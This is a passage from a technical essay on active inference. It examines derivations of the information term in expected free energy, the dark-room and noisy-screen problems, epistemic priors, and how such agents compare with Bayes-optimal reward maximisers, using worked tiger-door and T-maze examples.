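- The agent that maximised expected utility was equally likely to begin by waiting at the centre or by visiting the cue. If it visited the cue, it used what it learned. If it waited, it then moved to the left, right or lower arm without knowing where the cheese was.

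In the first trial, the utility agent waited and then entered the right arm. The paper describes this as the arm without the cheese, but also says that the agent collected a reward there.

The formula fully explains the first agent's behaviour but only partly explains that of the other two. All first moves have the same expected utility, so the utility agent should have entered an arm immediately as often as it made any other first move, yet it never did. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to its uncertainty about the cheese, but uncertainty alone does not make an arm worse for an agent that considers only expected utility. Similarly, once the information-seeking agent had seen the cue, no move offered any information, so it had no reason to avoid the arms.

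The utility agent's poor results are also weak evidence against reward maximisation, because the agent could choose only among ten fixed two-move plans. Friston and colleagues use a very similar maze and say it is designed to defeat agents that rely on expected utility, since every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. The plan "go to the cue, then to the arm it indicates" is not a fixed sequence. Its expected log preference is 5.76, against 0 for each of the ten fixed plans, so a reward maximiser that could choose it would visit the cue without any information term.

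## Where the information term comes from: rival derivations

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually add an information bonus to reward by hand because it helps an agent explore. Supporters of active inference claim that the information term in expected free energy follows from the same principle as perception. If so, the principle also determines how to weight a nat of information against a nat of preference. Otherwise, the term is one bonus among many, and a designer has to justify it by its results.

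### Free energy when the observation is known

The principle concerns variational free energy, which scores a belief against an observation the agent already has. Let p(o, s) be the agent's model of how observations and states go together, and let q(s) be any candidate belief about the state. Then

F(q) = E[log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

with the expectation taken under q. Splitting p(o, s) by the product rule, first one way and then the other, gives two readings:

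F(q) = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[log p(o | s)] = complexity − accuracy

F(q) = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

Complexity measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier belief p(s). Accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. In the second reading, the surprise of the observation, −log p(o), does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the belief Bayes' rule gives. An agent whose model is too large to apply Bayes' rule directly can therefore approximate this belief by searching for the q with the lowest free energy.

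Suppose the agent at the two doors hears "left" for the first time and considers three beliefs:

| New belief in tiger-left | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the report) | 0 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| 0.85 (Bayes' rule) | 0.270 | 0.423 | 0.693 |
| 1 (jumps to certainty) | 0.693 | 0.163 | 0.856 |

The correct belief has the lowest free energy, 0.693 nats, which is the surprise of a report that had even odds. The 0.270 nats in the same row measure how much the agent learned, and they add to its free energy. The new belief still lowers free energy overall because it improves accuracy by 0.607 nats.

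The free energy principle, from theoretical neuroscience, holds that living things persist by keeping their surprise low, and that perception and action both keep it low by minimising free energy.

### The same quantity in the future

The free energy principle does not apply directly to plans, because a plan leads to observations that the agent has not yet made. The usual argument for extending the principle is that an agent that always minimises free energy must also expect to choose plans that will minimise it. Since future observations are uncertain, the agent averages over them, and the result is supposed to be expected free energy.

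Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked whether the average really comes out that way. They kept the formula for variational free energy, replaced the model with the preference-biased model p̃(o, s), and averaged over the observations that plan π would bring. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[log Q(s | o) − log p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy is

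G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s)]

The only difference is in the first term. The free energy of the future contains the belief after the observation, as variational free energy does, while expected free energy contains the belief before it. Subtracting one from the other leaves E[log Q(s | o) − log Q(s | π)], which is the information gain, so

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in expected free energy by construction. They go further and argue that the natural extension discourages exploration, because it also has the form

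FEF(π) = −E[log p̃(o | s)] + information gain

An agent that minimises this quantity seems to learn as little as it can, just as complexity counts against a belief in the present.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second depends on the biased model. Under the usual assumption, p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) Q(s | o), the beliefs in the formula cancel and the free energy of the future is minus the expected log preference. The apparent penalty on information is cancelled by an equal information gain of opposite sign in the neighbouring term. This agent is therefore the same as the scoring agent, which neither seeks nor avoids information it cannot use. The paper derives the same formula in an appendix but keeps the stronger claim in the main text.

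The penalty is real if the agent has no separate preferences and the biased model is just its own forecast. The free energy of the future then equals the entropy of the predicted observations, which is 0 for the recording and 0.693 nats for the perfect sensor, the first listen and the coin toss. Such an agent avoids information and noise equally.

### Attempts to rescue the derivation

Variational free energy is useful partly because it is an upper bound on surprise, so an agent that lowers it also limits its surprise. The free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on expected surprise under the preferences. Expected free energy is not, because with exact inference it equals that expected surprise minus the information gain. An agent can therefore lower it without lowering expected surprise. For the perfect sensor, expected free energy is 0.307 while expected surprise stays at 1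 (leaving out the constant, as before). With approximate inference, expected free energy is an upper bound only when the error in the agent's beliefs exceeds the information it expects to gain.

One derivation starts from expected surprise and uses the earlier belief Q(s | π) where the standard proof uses the later one. This gives the right expression inside the average, but the average treats states and observations as independent. For the first listen, the mistake turns a reduction of 0.270 nats into a penalty of 0.337. One can repair the derivation by assuming that states and observations really are independent, or that the belief after an observation equals the belief before it, but either assumption makes the information gain zero. Millidge and colleagues also find the second assumption in a proof from Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral dissertation.

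They do not object to using expected free energy. They accept that seeking information may reduce expected surprise in the long run, and that the gap closes once the agent has nothing left to learn, but the same is ordinarily true of exploration bonuses. They also limit their result to problems with discrete time steps, since the free energy principle was first formulated in continuous time, where a deeper connection may exist.

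### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues then proposed a substitute. An agent, they reason, should act so that what it predicts comes close to what it desires, and this should hold for states and observations together:

FEEF(π) = D(Q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s))

They name this the free energy of the expected future. With the usual biased model, it splits into

FEEF(π) = E[D(P(o | s) ‖ p̃(o))] − information gain

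The second term is the same as in expected free energy, so they infer that agents with either objective will explore identically. They add that the new objective also works for perception, because the formula reduces to variational free energy once the observation is known. An agent could therefore use one objective for both perceiving and planning.

The claim about exploration fails because, as in the earlier split of outcome divergence, the first term changes along with the information gain. Splitting the same divergence by the product rule shows what is left:

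FEEF(π) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E[D(Q(s | o) ‖ p̃(s | o))]

The first part is outcome divergence. The second compares the agent's later belief with the biased model's, and with exact inference it is zero because the model uses that belief. In the 2021 paper that separated scoring from matching, Millidge and colleagues rely on the fact that this second part is never negative to show that a joint divergence is an upper bound on outcome divergence. When the bound is exact,

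free energy of the expected future = outcome divergence = expected free energy − ambiguity

An agent with this objective is therefore a matching agent and, like any other, cannot tell a perfect sensor from a coin toss when it prefers their possible reports equally. Millidge and colleagues notice that the ambiguity term is missing and describe its absence as a further source of exploration, since it draws the agent to places where its model is unsure what it will observe, but in the two-door example it draws the agent to noise.

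They suggest that one could argue the free energy principle requires their objective, because it covers both perception and planning, but they leave open which objective the principle requires. If the argument succeeded, the principle would support matching rather than a preference for information over noise.

### Tests on reinforcement learning tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) built an agent around the substitute and tested it on standard benchmarks. At the time, most active inference programs handled only small, discrete problems. The agent saw the full state of its world but had to learn how its actions changed that state and which states brought reward.

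With the state visible, only parameter information gain mattered. The agent estimated it with a set of neural networks, each trained on different batches of its experience. Every network predicted the next state as a bell curve, and the estimate was

parameter information gain ≈ entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

This is the earlier definition, with the networks representing the possible rules. Unlike the entropy of a single bell curve, the entropy of an average of several has no exact formula, so the program approximated it from the distances between sampled predictions.

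To choose an action, the agent sampled 700 plans of 30 steps, kept the best 70, sampled new plans around those, and repeated this for seven rounds. It then carried out the first action and planned again.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: build up momentum to climb a hill; reward only at the top | Same agent without the information term; agent drawn to high predicted variance | Best possible performance after one episode; on average, the others failed to explore well |
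| Cup Catch: swing a ball into a cup; reward only for a catch | The same two | All similar, levelling off after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah: make a two-legged figure run or flip; frequent rewards | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially better |
| Ant Maze: explore a maze; no reward | Random actions | Covered much more of the maze in 35 episodes |

Mountain Car gives the clearest evidence for the information term, because the comparison there removes only that term from the agent. In Cup Catch, directed exploration adds little because random movements find the reward. Half Cheetah gives weaker evidence, because the agent is compared with soft actor-critic, which learns without a model of its world, and methods that use a model typically need far less experience. The results are averages over only four or five runs.

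None of these tests could distinguish the new objective from expected free energy. The agent modelled reward as a bell curve with a fixed variance of 1, so ambiguity was the same for every plan, about 1.42 nats per step. Its preference was another bell curve of variance 1, centred on the highest possible reward. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared difference between their centres:

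preference term = (predicted reward − highest reward)² ÷ 2

In Mountain Car this penalty is 0 at the goal and 0.5 everywhere else. Until the agent has found the goal, it predicts about the same reward everywhere, so only the information term gives it a direction. Squaring also makes the agent averse to risk, so the "reward" agent in the comparison was not quite a reward maximiser. If the highest reward is 1, a certain reward of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.125, whereas an even chance of 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of 0.25.

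Tschantz and colleagues in effect tested a squared-error reward plus a bonus for information about parameters. They left comparing their objective with expected free energy to future work. Millidge and colleagues compared the two in theory later in 2020, but did not run the agents against each other.

### One divergence for perception and action

While Millidge and his co-authors began with free energy, Hafner and colleagues began with the divergence itself. Let x stand for everything the agent senses, and let z stand for the remaining variables, called latent variables, which may include hidden states, the rules of the world, or the agent's own actions. The actual distribution p(x, z) describes what happens, including the agent's beliefs and behaviour. A target distribution τ(x, z) describes what should happen. The agent minimises

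D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z))

which they call the Action Perception Divergence. Perception lowers it by adjusting beliefs to fit the inputs, and action lowers it by changing the inputs. The target works both as the model under which the agent forms its beliefs and as its preferences. It can include a factor exp(r(x)) for a task's reward.

To find an information term, write each joint distribution as a product and group the factors:

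D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log τ(x) − log τ(z | x)]

= E[D(p(x | z) ‖ τ(x))] − E[log τ(z | x) − log p(z)]

The first term measures how far the inputs are from the preferred inputs. The second, which the agent maximises, compares beliefs about z with and without the inputs. It equals the mutual information between x and z minus the expected divergence of p(z | x) from τ(z | x), so it cannot exceed the mutual information. Hafner and colleagues call it an information bound.

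Whether the bound rewards information depends on the target. A factorised target, τ(x) τ(z), treats inputs and latent variables as independent. Its τ(z | x) is just τ(z), so the bound can never be positive, and the whole divergence becomes

D(p(x) ‖ τ(x)) + D(p(z) ‖ τ(z)) + I(x; z)

The objective now penalises mutual information. An expressive target, such as a flexible neural network, can represent how inputs depend on latent variables. The bound then rises towards the mutual information as the target's conditional beliefs improve.

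The two-door example shows how much this choice matters. Let x be a report and z the tiger's position, both with an even target. The middle column uses the correct posterior for each source of reports, and the last column uses a fixed target in which 95% of reports name the tiger's true side.

| Source of the report | Factorised target | Correct posterior as target | Fixed target, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
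| Perfect sensor | 0.693 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Hearing, first listen | 0.270 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0.830 |
| Recording | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.524 |

With the factorised target, the agent does best with the coin. With the correct posterior, the preference term cancels the information term, so the total is again outcome divergence. Only the fixed target makes the agent favour good sensors over coins, and it does so because the designer specified in it that reports should reveal the tiger. Because this target is also the agent's model, an agent whose hearing is 85% reliable will treat its hearing as 95% reliable.

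### Which variable gives which drive

The framework works better for classifying objectives. Hafner and colleagues separate the agent's past inputs from its future ones. For past inputs, raising the information bound means forming beliefs that capture what the agent has seen. For future inputs, it means choosing actions whose results will be informative. Past actions and skills are already fixed, so they add nothing to the part for past inputs and affect only the future.

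| Latent variable | Target | Resulting drive |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Factorised | Varied actions, as in soft actor-critic |
| Actions | Expressive | Empowerment |
| Skills (lasting modes of behaviour) | Expressive | Learning skills with distinct results |
| Hidden states | Expressive | Representing past inputs, and state information gain |
| Parameters | Expressive | Learning a model, and parameter information gain, as in VIME |

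A designer who includes several latent variables gets several drives at once. The table also shows combinations that nobody has tried, and identifying these is one of the paper's stated aims. But the framework does not determine which variables or target an agent should have. Hafner and colleagues point out that a KL divergence can describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour, because that behaviour can be taken as the target, so the framework's generality gives no reason to build an agent that seeks information.

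The paper, which Hafner and colleagues presented at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning, contains no experiments and relies on earlier successes of the methods it classifies.

In an appendix, Hafner and colleagues write that active inference maximises the probability of inputs, while their approach matches a distribution. They add that a target can recover expected free energy if it includes the entropy of the system's actual inputs. In the notation used here, this means multiplying the biased model by exp(−H(O | s)), where H(O | s) is the noise in the observations from state s. Taking the logarithm then adds ambiguity to outcome divergence, so the penalty that distinguishes a sensor from a coin can also enter through the target.

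### The dark room

An agent that only minimised surprise could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it. Critics of the free energy principle use this case to argue that living things can't be aiming for low surprise. The two-door agent with no separate preferences behaves as they predict when it chooses the recording that always plays "left", and the SMIRL agent did too when it stood still in a maze.

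The usual reply is that surprise depends on a model, and an animal's model predicts food, warmth and movement, so a starving animal in a dark room would find its condition very surprising. In the formulas, this means replacing the agent's forecast with a preference distribution. The dark room then loses its special attraction, because with even preferences over "left" and "right", the recording is as surprising as any other source. But the result now depends entirely on the agent's preferences. An agent could equally prefer darkness, and the reply gives it no reason to seek information it cannot use.

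A second reply is that an agent minimising expected free energy leaves the room because it has nothing to learn there. This describes the formula correctly, but it isn't evidence that the free energy principle produces curiosity, because the dispute is about whether the information term can be derived from that principle. The term also shrinks as the agent learns, so without preferences a well-informed agent has no more reason to leave than to stay.

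Hafner and colleagues accept that minimising surprise can have trivial solutions, and argue that minimising divergence avoids them. An agent with a flexible model has to match the whole range of inputs the model allows, so it should seek out many situations, in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them. They expect the agent to avoid inputs its model can never predict.

The noisy screen shows a difficulty with this. Take 100 frames and a model that initially considers every probability of a white frame equally likely. Compare a screen that is always black with one that is black or white at random:

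| Screen | Average surprise of 100 frames | Entropy of the frames | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always black | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Random | 70.9 | 69.3 | 1.6 |

An agent that minimises surprise chooses the black screen, the equivalent of the dark room. An agent that minimises divergence chooses the random screen, because even odds are well within what the model allows and the random frames cover much more of its range. The reply therefore avoids the dark-room problem but leads to the noisy-television problem.

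Hafner and colleagues add that when inputs are equally noisy everywhere, matching reduces to minimising surprise, and the information terms prevent a collapse. This argument again relies on information terms that depend on the target.

### Planning as inference, with added priors

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, published in June 2026, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries try to bring planning back under variational free energy. They build on earlier work that subtracted an information term from free energy whenever the agent reasoned about the future. They wanted a single objective for all of the agent's reasoning, so they kept free energy unchanged and modified the model instead.

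Their model begins with the agent's ordinary predictions about plans, states, observations and rules, together with a preference distribution over states. They then multiply it by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors:

prior for a plan ∝ exp(entropy of the states it leads to)

prior for a sequence of states ∝ exp(−ambiguity of those states)

prior for states and observations together ∝ exp(information gained about the rules)

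The agent calculates all three from q, its current distribution over everything it is uncertain about. The main result is that the free energy of the enlarged model equals

average expected free energy of the plans + complexity + a constant

Complexity is the divergence of q from the agent's ordinary predictions. If q matches those predictions for every plan, and the prior over plans is uniform, the best distribution over plans is the softmax of negative expected free energy with a precision of 1.

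The proof is mostly algebra. Free energy subtracts the logarithm of each factor in the model, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The first prior therefore contributes minus the entropy of the states, which combines with the preferences to form the state divergence. The second contributes ambiguity, and the third subtracts novelty. Together, the divergence, ambiguity and novelty terms make up expected free energy as the paper defines it.

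Nuijten and colleagues tested the result in three simulated worlds. The first was a T-shaped maze with a cue, much like the mouse's. In the second, the Reactivity Maze, a knob controlled how reliably the agent's moves worked. The agent earned 1 if it reached the correct one of two goals with the knob at its highest setting, and lost 1 at a wrong location. It could settle for a safe 0.33, or first visit a cue that identified the correct goal. The third, DoorKey, was a 6-by-6 grid in which the agent saw only the nine cells around it and had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

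They compared the full objective with two that lacked the added priors. One included only preferences, so it was prone to plan as if chance events would turn out well. The other corrected for that optimism. They also ran two existing planners that minimise expected free energy, one using fixed plans and the other using the recursive method.

| Planner | T-maze: success | Reactivity Maze: average reward | DoorKey: success |
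|---|---|---|---|
| With the added priors | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Preferences only | 48% | 0.33 | 4% |
| Preferences, optimism corrected | 52% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Recursive expected free energy | 100% | 0.96 | not run |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100% | 0.56 | not run |

Each planner ran for 200 episodes in the first two worlds and 100 in DoorKey. The planner with the added priors always visited a cue, and the two planners without an information term never did. In the Reactivity Maze, the fixed-plan method visited the cue in only 66% of episodes, because a fixed plan cannot account for how the agent will respond to what it finds.

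These results support the claim that adding the priors is enough to make an agent seek information. Nuijten and colleagues also call the priors necessary, but that holds only among the planners they compared. The planners without the priors chose actions according to the agent's location, so they could not represent the plan "go where the cue points". A Bayes-optimal agent can represent that plan, and would visit the cue even without the priors because the cue helps it reach the reward.

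In DoorKey, the priors made no difference to success, and the agent with them took about three more steps on average. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent discovers the key and door by moving around. They present DoorKey mainly as evidence that their method scales, since the two existing planners have to list every state and could not run there. DoorKey is still small compared with the task Tschantz and colleagues tackled in 2020, when they controlled a running figure whose state took 17 numbers to describe, though their agent could see that state.

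### Do the priors explain the information term?

An ordinary prior is what the agent believed before it had evidence. The epistemic priors instead depend on q, the result of the inference they are supposed to guide. In the T-maze, the agent expects to learn at the cue which of two equally likely arms has the reward, so the third prior multiplies the weight of going to the cue by exp(0.693), or 2. After the agent has read the cue, the factor falls to 1, although the place itself has not changed.

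This dependence also weakens the link with variational free energy. Ordinary variational free energy can never fall below the surprise of the observation, whatever belief the agent tries, and that was the reason for minimising it. Here the model changes whenever q does, so there is no such fixed lower bound. The "constant" in the result is constant only if the priors remain unnormalised, because the sums that would normalise them also depend on q. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge the circular dependence and report that their program still settled on a solution in every world they tried.

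They also say openly that they constructed the priors so that expected free energy would appear. The derivation therefore restates the information term. A successful explanation would start from assumptions one could accept without already wanting the conclusion, and it would exclude some alternatives. This derivation excludes very little. By the same proof, a prior proportional to exp(empowerment) would produce an agent that seeks influence, and one proportional to exp(−information gain) would produce an agent that avoids learning.

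The method's benefits are practical. Engineers can plan with the same software they use for other inference problems, and the agent gets a rule that responds to the state it reaches instead of a fixed sequence of actions. These benefits hold even if the added priors have no deeper justification.

The proof also doesn't settle the weight of information. The paper's ambiguity term assumes that the rules are known, while its novelty term rewards learning them, which is the double count found earlier in Waldeck's objective. In the T-maze, all places except the cue give random observations, so the ambiguity prior halves their weight, while the novelty prior doubles the cue's. The cue ends up with four times the weight of other places, an advantage of 1.386 nats for a fact that carries 0.693 nats of information. Removing the double count would reduce the advantage to 0.693 nats, squaring the novelty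 prior would raise it to 2.079, and the proof would work equally well with either change.

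## How the combined agent compares with the best reward maximiser

The Bayes-optimal policy earns 5.16 on average at the two doors, and no agent with the same model can expect more. An agent that minimises expected free energy can equal that figure. How close it comes depends on how strongly its preferences favour reward and whether its plans take future observations into account.

### Sharpening the preferences

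Suppose a designer derives the preferences from rewards at temperature τ. Multiplying expected free energy by τ puts it in units of reward:

τ × G(π) = −expected total reward − τ × information gain + a constant

Lowering the temperature sharpens the agent's preferences and shrinks the information term, but leaves the expected reward unchanged. Information gain is bounded because an agent cannot learn more than there is to know, so at a low enough temperature the information term cannot outweigh a given difference in expected reward. If the best plan's expected reward is 1 unit higher than the next best plan's, and their information gains differ by at most 0.693 nats, the agent prefers the best plan at any temperature below 1.44.

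Da Costa and colleagues prove their theorems in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and that its beliefs are exact. In this limit, the open-loop plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one of the plans with the highest expected reward. They need the limit because, at a temperature of exactly zero, any plan that might miss the best outcome has infinite expected free energy.

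When several plans earn the same reward, the remaining terms break the tie. Da Costa and colleagues put preferences on states, so the agent picks the plan with the highest state entropy minus ambiguity. They describe this as keeping options open and making observations as informative as possible, but neither description quite fits. A coin toss raises state entropy as much as a real choice would, and a perfect sensor scores no higher in the tie-break than the recording that always plays "left", because the preferences are on states.

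The theorem about plans does not guarantee that the agent will decide well over several steps, even when it can see everything. Suppose it can take a sure reward of 5, or enter a room where a coin toss places the tiger behind one of two doors, in full view. The best policy is to enter, look, and open the door without the tiger for a reward of 10. But the only open-loop plans that enter the room are "enter, then open left" and "enter, then open right", and each is worth −45, so the agent takes the 5.

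This is why Da Costa and colleagues find that the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences, is guaranteed to maximise reward only when one decision remains. A recursive scheme is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps, because in the limit it is the same as backward induction. They expect the recursive scheme to "vastly outperform" the standard one in most reward tasks, though their theorems do not show how large the difference is.

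### Planning as if nothing more will be seen

Wei measures the difference by rewriting each agent as a decision problem over beliefs. Each problem is defined by what counts as reward and how the agent expects its belief to change.

| Planner | Reward at each step | Next belief in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Expected reward | Updated on each possible observation |
| Naive | Expected reward | Predicted, with no observation |
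| Expected free energy of fixed plans | Expected reward plus information gain | Predicted, with no observation |
| Recursive expected free energy | Expected reward plus information gain | Updated on each possible observation |

The naive planner updates its belief correctly when observations arrive. Its only mistake is to plan as if no more will come. The standard scheme becomes this planner in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences.

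In the two-door problem, the naive planner does worse the further it looks ahead. At a lead of 1, opening a door is worth −6.5. A planner that looks six steps ahead calculates that listening six times is worth −6, so it listens. With a seven-step horizon, listening every time is worth −7, so the planner opens a door. In both cases, the planner values listening only as a way to put off a bad choice, and a longer horizon adds to the total penalty for listening.

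Now add information gain at a temperature of 50, so that each nat counts as 50 units of reward. Opening a door also reveals where the tiger is, so that action earns whatever information remains. (As before, the constant is left out.)

| Steps planned | Naive: opens at a lead of | Naive: expected total | With information: opens at a lead of | With information: expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
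| 1 | 2 | 3.99 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 to 6 | 2 | 3.99 | 3 | 5.16 |
| 7 to 44 | 1 | −7.5 | 3 | 5.16 |
| More than 45 | 0 | −45 | 3 | 5.16 |

With at least two steps of planning, adding the information term makes the naive planner act like the Bayes-optimal one. At a lead of 2, listening again brings 0.035 nats, worth 1.75 units, which exceeds the penalty of 1. At a lead of 3, it brings only 0.0066 nats, worth 0.33 units, so the agent stops. The agent still does not account for the possibility that a report could change which door it opens. The bonus just happens to fall below the penalty at about the point where further reports stop being useful.

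Wei calls expected free energy an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy in the sense that its information term substitutes for the value of information, which the naive planner leaves out.

The substitute does not distinguish useful information from useless information. Wei concludes that an agent minimising expected free energy will follow a Bayes-optimal policy at a suitable temperature, but such a temperature need not exist. Suppose the agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to learn how the coin landed in the other room. It will do so at any temperature above 1.44, but it will wait for a lead of 3 only at temperatures above about 29. No temperature therefore makes it both wait for that lead and decline the useless information about the coin.

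### The regret bound

Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the Bayes-optimal policy. To bound it, Wei first limits what an observation can be worth. For a single decision,

value of an observation ≤ R_max × √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty in absolute size. The reasoning is that an observation matters only as far as it moves the belief, and the information gain limits how far that is on average. For the first listen the limit is 73.5, and the true value is 38.5. For the second listen, when the agent must open a door straight afterwards, the limit is 53.9 and the true value is 0. Information gain therefore caps the value of an observation without guaranteeing that it has any.

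Wei's main theorem applies this idea to an unlimited future with discount factor γ:

regret of the naive planner ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max K ÷ (1 − γ)²

regret with the information term ≤ the same − (C + 1) K ÷ (1 − γ)

The number ε is the average amount by which the naive planner undervalues the actions the Bayes-optimal agent takes. Dividing ε by 1 − γ gives the total over the effective horizon, which is 20 steps when γ is 0.95.

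The next term comes from forecasting beliefs wrongly. K is the average information the Bayes-optimal agent gains per step, so the term is large when the naive planner ignores a lot of information. The horizon is squared because a wrong forecast at one step distorts the value of everything after it. C limits how much more often the agent can encounter any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does.

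The subtraction in the second line comes from the information term. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 100, it reduces the forecasting term by only one part in 1,900. It lowers only an upper bound on regret, so an agent with a smaller upper bound may still have higher regret.

The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the agent with the information term undervalues the Bayes-optimal actions no more than the naive planner does, which is close to part of what one would like to prove. Another is that every step brings at least 2 nats of information. This is a mathematical convenience, since √(2x) is no larger than x only when x is at least 2. But seven equally likely states contain less than 2 nats in total, and the two doors contain 0.693. A third is that the reward gained from acting on observations outweighs the information bonus the agent loses as it learns. Wei's more general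 lemma does not need these assumptions, but under it any difference between the agent's reward and the true one, including an information bonus, raises the upper bound instead of lowering it.

Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and notes that in many problems the hidden information runs out within a few steps, after which the three planners hardly differ. The theorem is better read as a formal account of why the information term might help than as an estimate of how much it helps.

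### A reward for being unsure

The bonus also changes which beliefs are valuable. In an ordinary POMDP, the value function is convex in the belief, so certainty is valuable. Wei proves that the reward in expected free energy is concave in the belief. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations, which is concave, minus ambiguity, which is linear. It is therefore largest at intermediate beliefs and falls as the agent approaches certainty.

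This reward includes a bonus only when the agent learns something new. That does little harm in the two-door problem, because the tiger stays put and the agent runs out of things to learn. But suppose the agent can shuffle the tiger at random for a penalty of 1. Starting from an even belief, two listens yield 0.415 nats, which add 20.8 units at a temperature of 50, while the two listens and a shuffle incur a total penalty of 3. An agent with a long horizon would listen until it had little left to learn, shuffle, and start again. It would never open a door, and its task reward would fall without limit.

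One alternative is to reward the agent at each step for how little uncertainty remains, so shuffling the tiger would lower the agent's score. Wei shows that this reward is convex, like the value function, and suggests that it may distract the agent less.

### Beliefs about future beliefs

Friston and colleagues repair the forecast itself. They call their method sophisticated inference, borrowing a term that economists use for having beliefs about beliefs. An unsophisticated agent asks what would happen if it took an action. A sophisticated one also asks what it would then believe, and what it would do next. Its expected free energy is recursive:

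G(b, a) = g(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) × G(b′, a′)

Here g(b, a) is the expected free energy of the next step alone, b′ is the belief after observation o, and a′ is the action the agent would choose at b′. This is the Bellman equation for beliefs, with g in place of the reward. (In the original version the agent averages over its possible next actions, weighted by a softmax, instead of assuming the best one.)

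Friston and colleagues limit the computation the search needs by cutting off any branch of possible actions and observations whose probability falls below 1/16. This risks discarding rare but disastrous futures.

The agents completed 32 trials of two moves each in a T-shaped maze with a cue that was right 95% of the time. The reward had a preference value of 2 nats, and the punishment in the other arm had a value of −2 nats. After the first few trials the reward was always on the left, and the agents could carry over what they had learned. A sophisticated agent that planned two moves ahead visited the cue until trial 16, then began going straight to the left arm. An agent that planned one move ahead switched at trial 10, although it was less sure of its early choices.

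Friston and colleagues then made the cue mildly unpleasant by giving it a penalty of 1. The two-move planner still visited it. The one-move planner stayed at the centre in every trial and never found the reward, because visiting the cue would have gained it only 0.495 nats of information, less than the penalty.

They rightly present this as an advantage of sophistication, but, as in the mouse's maze, foresight is enough without the information term. Visiting the cue is worth −1 in the first move, and following it is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 in the second, so the total of 0.8 is better than staying put. In another of their simulations, a rat had to get round a barrier of unpleasant squares in an 8-by-8 grid. The rat knew where the unpleasant squares were, and its objective contained no information term. It got stuck when it planned one or three moves ahead and took the shortest path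 when it planned four.

In the two-door problem, the information term that helped the naive planner doesn't affect the choices of a recursive planner with a long enough horizon. An agent that listens several times and then opens a door learns 0.693 nats in total, some from listening and the rest from seeing what is behind the door. This total is the same however many times the agent listens. The term therefore adds the same bonus to every policy that ends with an open door, and the recursive planner follows the Bayes-optimal policy at any temperature.

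### Contingent plans without a tree search

Must an agent search a tree to plan this way? Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, published in July, argue that it need not. They start from the epistemic priors that put expected free energy inside an ordinary inference problem. The agent infers a joint distribution q over its future states and actions, and a rule for acting can then be read off by conditioning:

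q(action | state) = q(action, state) ÷ q(state)

In the room with the visible tiger, for instance, an agent that infers states and actions jointly follows the rule "open right if the tiger is on the left". If it infers them separately, its distribution over actions is the same for every state, so the rule becomes a fixed sequence of actions.

The test used the Reactivity Maze, where the agent moves from the cue to a random location. No fixed sequence of moves can then reliably reach the goal, even if the agent knows which goal is correct. The best outcome is again worth 1 and the safe option 0.33. Each planner looked three steps ahead, replanned after every observation, and ran for 100 episodes.

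| Planner | Information term | Later actions can depend on the state | Visited the cue | Best outcome | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors, joint distribution | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0.967 |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% | 0.927 |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | Yes | No | 55% | 12% | 0.065 |
| Epistemic priors, separate distributions | Yes | No | 100% | 1% | −0.060 |
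| Preferences only, optimism corrected | No | Yes | 0% | 44% | −0.120 |
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0.330 |

The most informative result is in the fourth row. That agent has the same objective as the one in the first row and went to the cue every time, yet it almost never reached the best outcome. It could learn which goal was correct but could not make plans that depended on the answer. The gap between the top two rows could be due to chance, which supports the claim that a tree search isn't essential. Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that their method is faster or scales better.

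They also conclude that neither ingredient is enough alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two planners without an information term ignored the cue, which a Bayes-optimal agent would have used. The likely reason is that the experiment lets later actions depend on the agent's location and on which goal is correct, even if the agent has not visited the cue. Such a planner assumes that it will know the correct goal when it needs to, which is the flaw in QMDP, so it assigns no value to visiting the cue. The information term made up for this flaw. The corrected planner's results fit this explanation, since it headed for a goal in every episode and picked the right one in 44% of them, about as often as by guessing.

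### When an information term can raise reward

The general result takes one line. Let J be a policy's expected reward, I its expected information gain and w the weight on information. If a policy maximises J + wI, then

reward lost against the Bayes-optimal policy ≤ w × (its information gain − the Bayes-optimal policy's)

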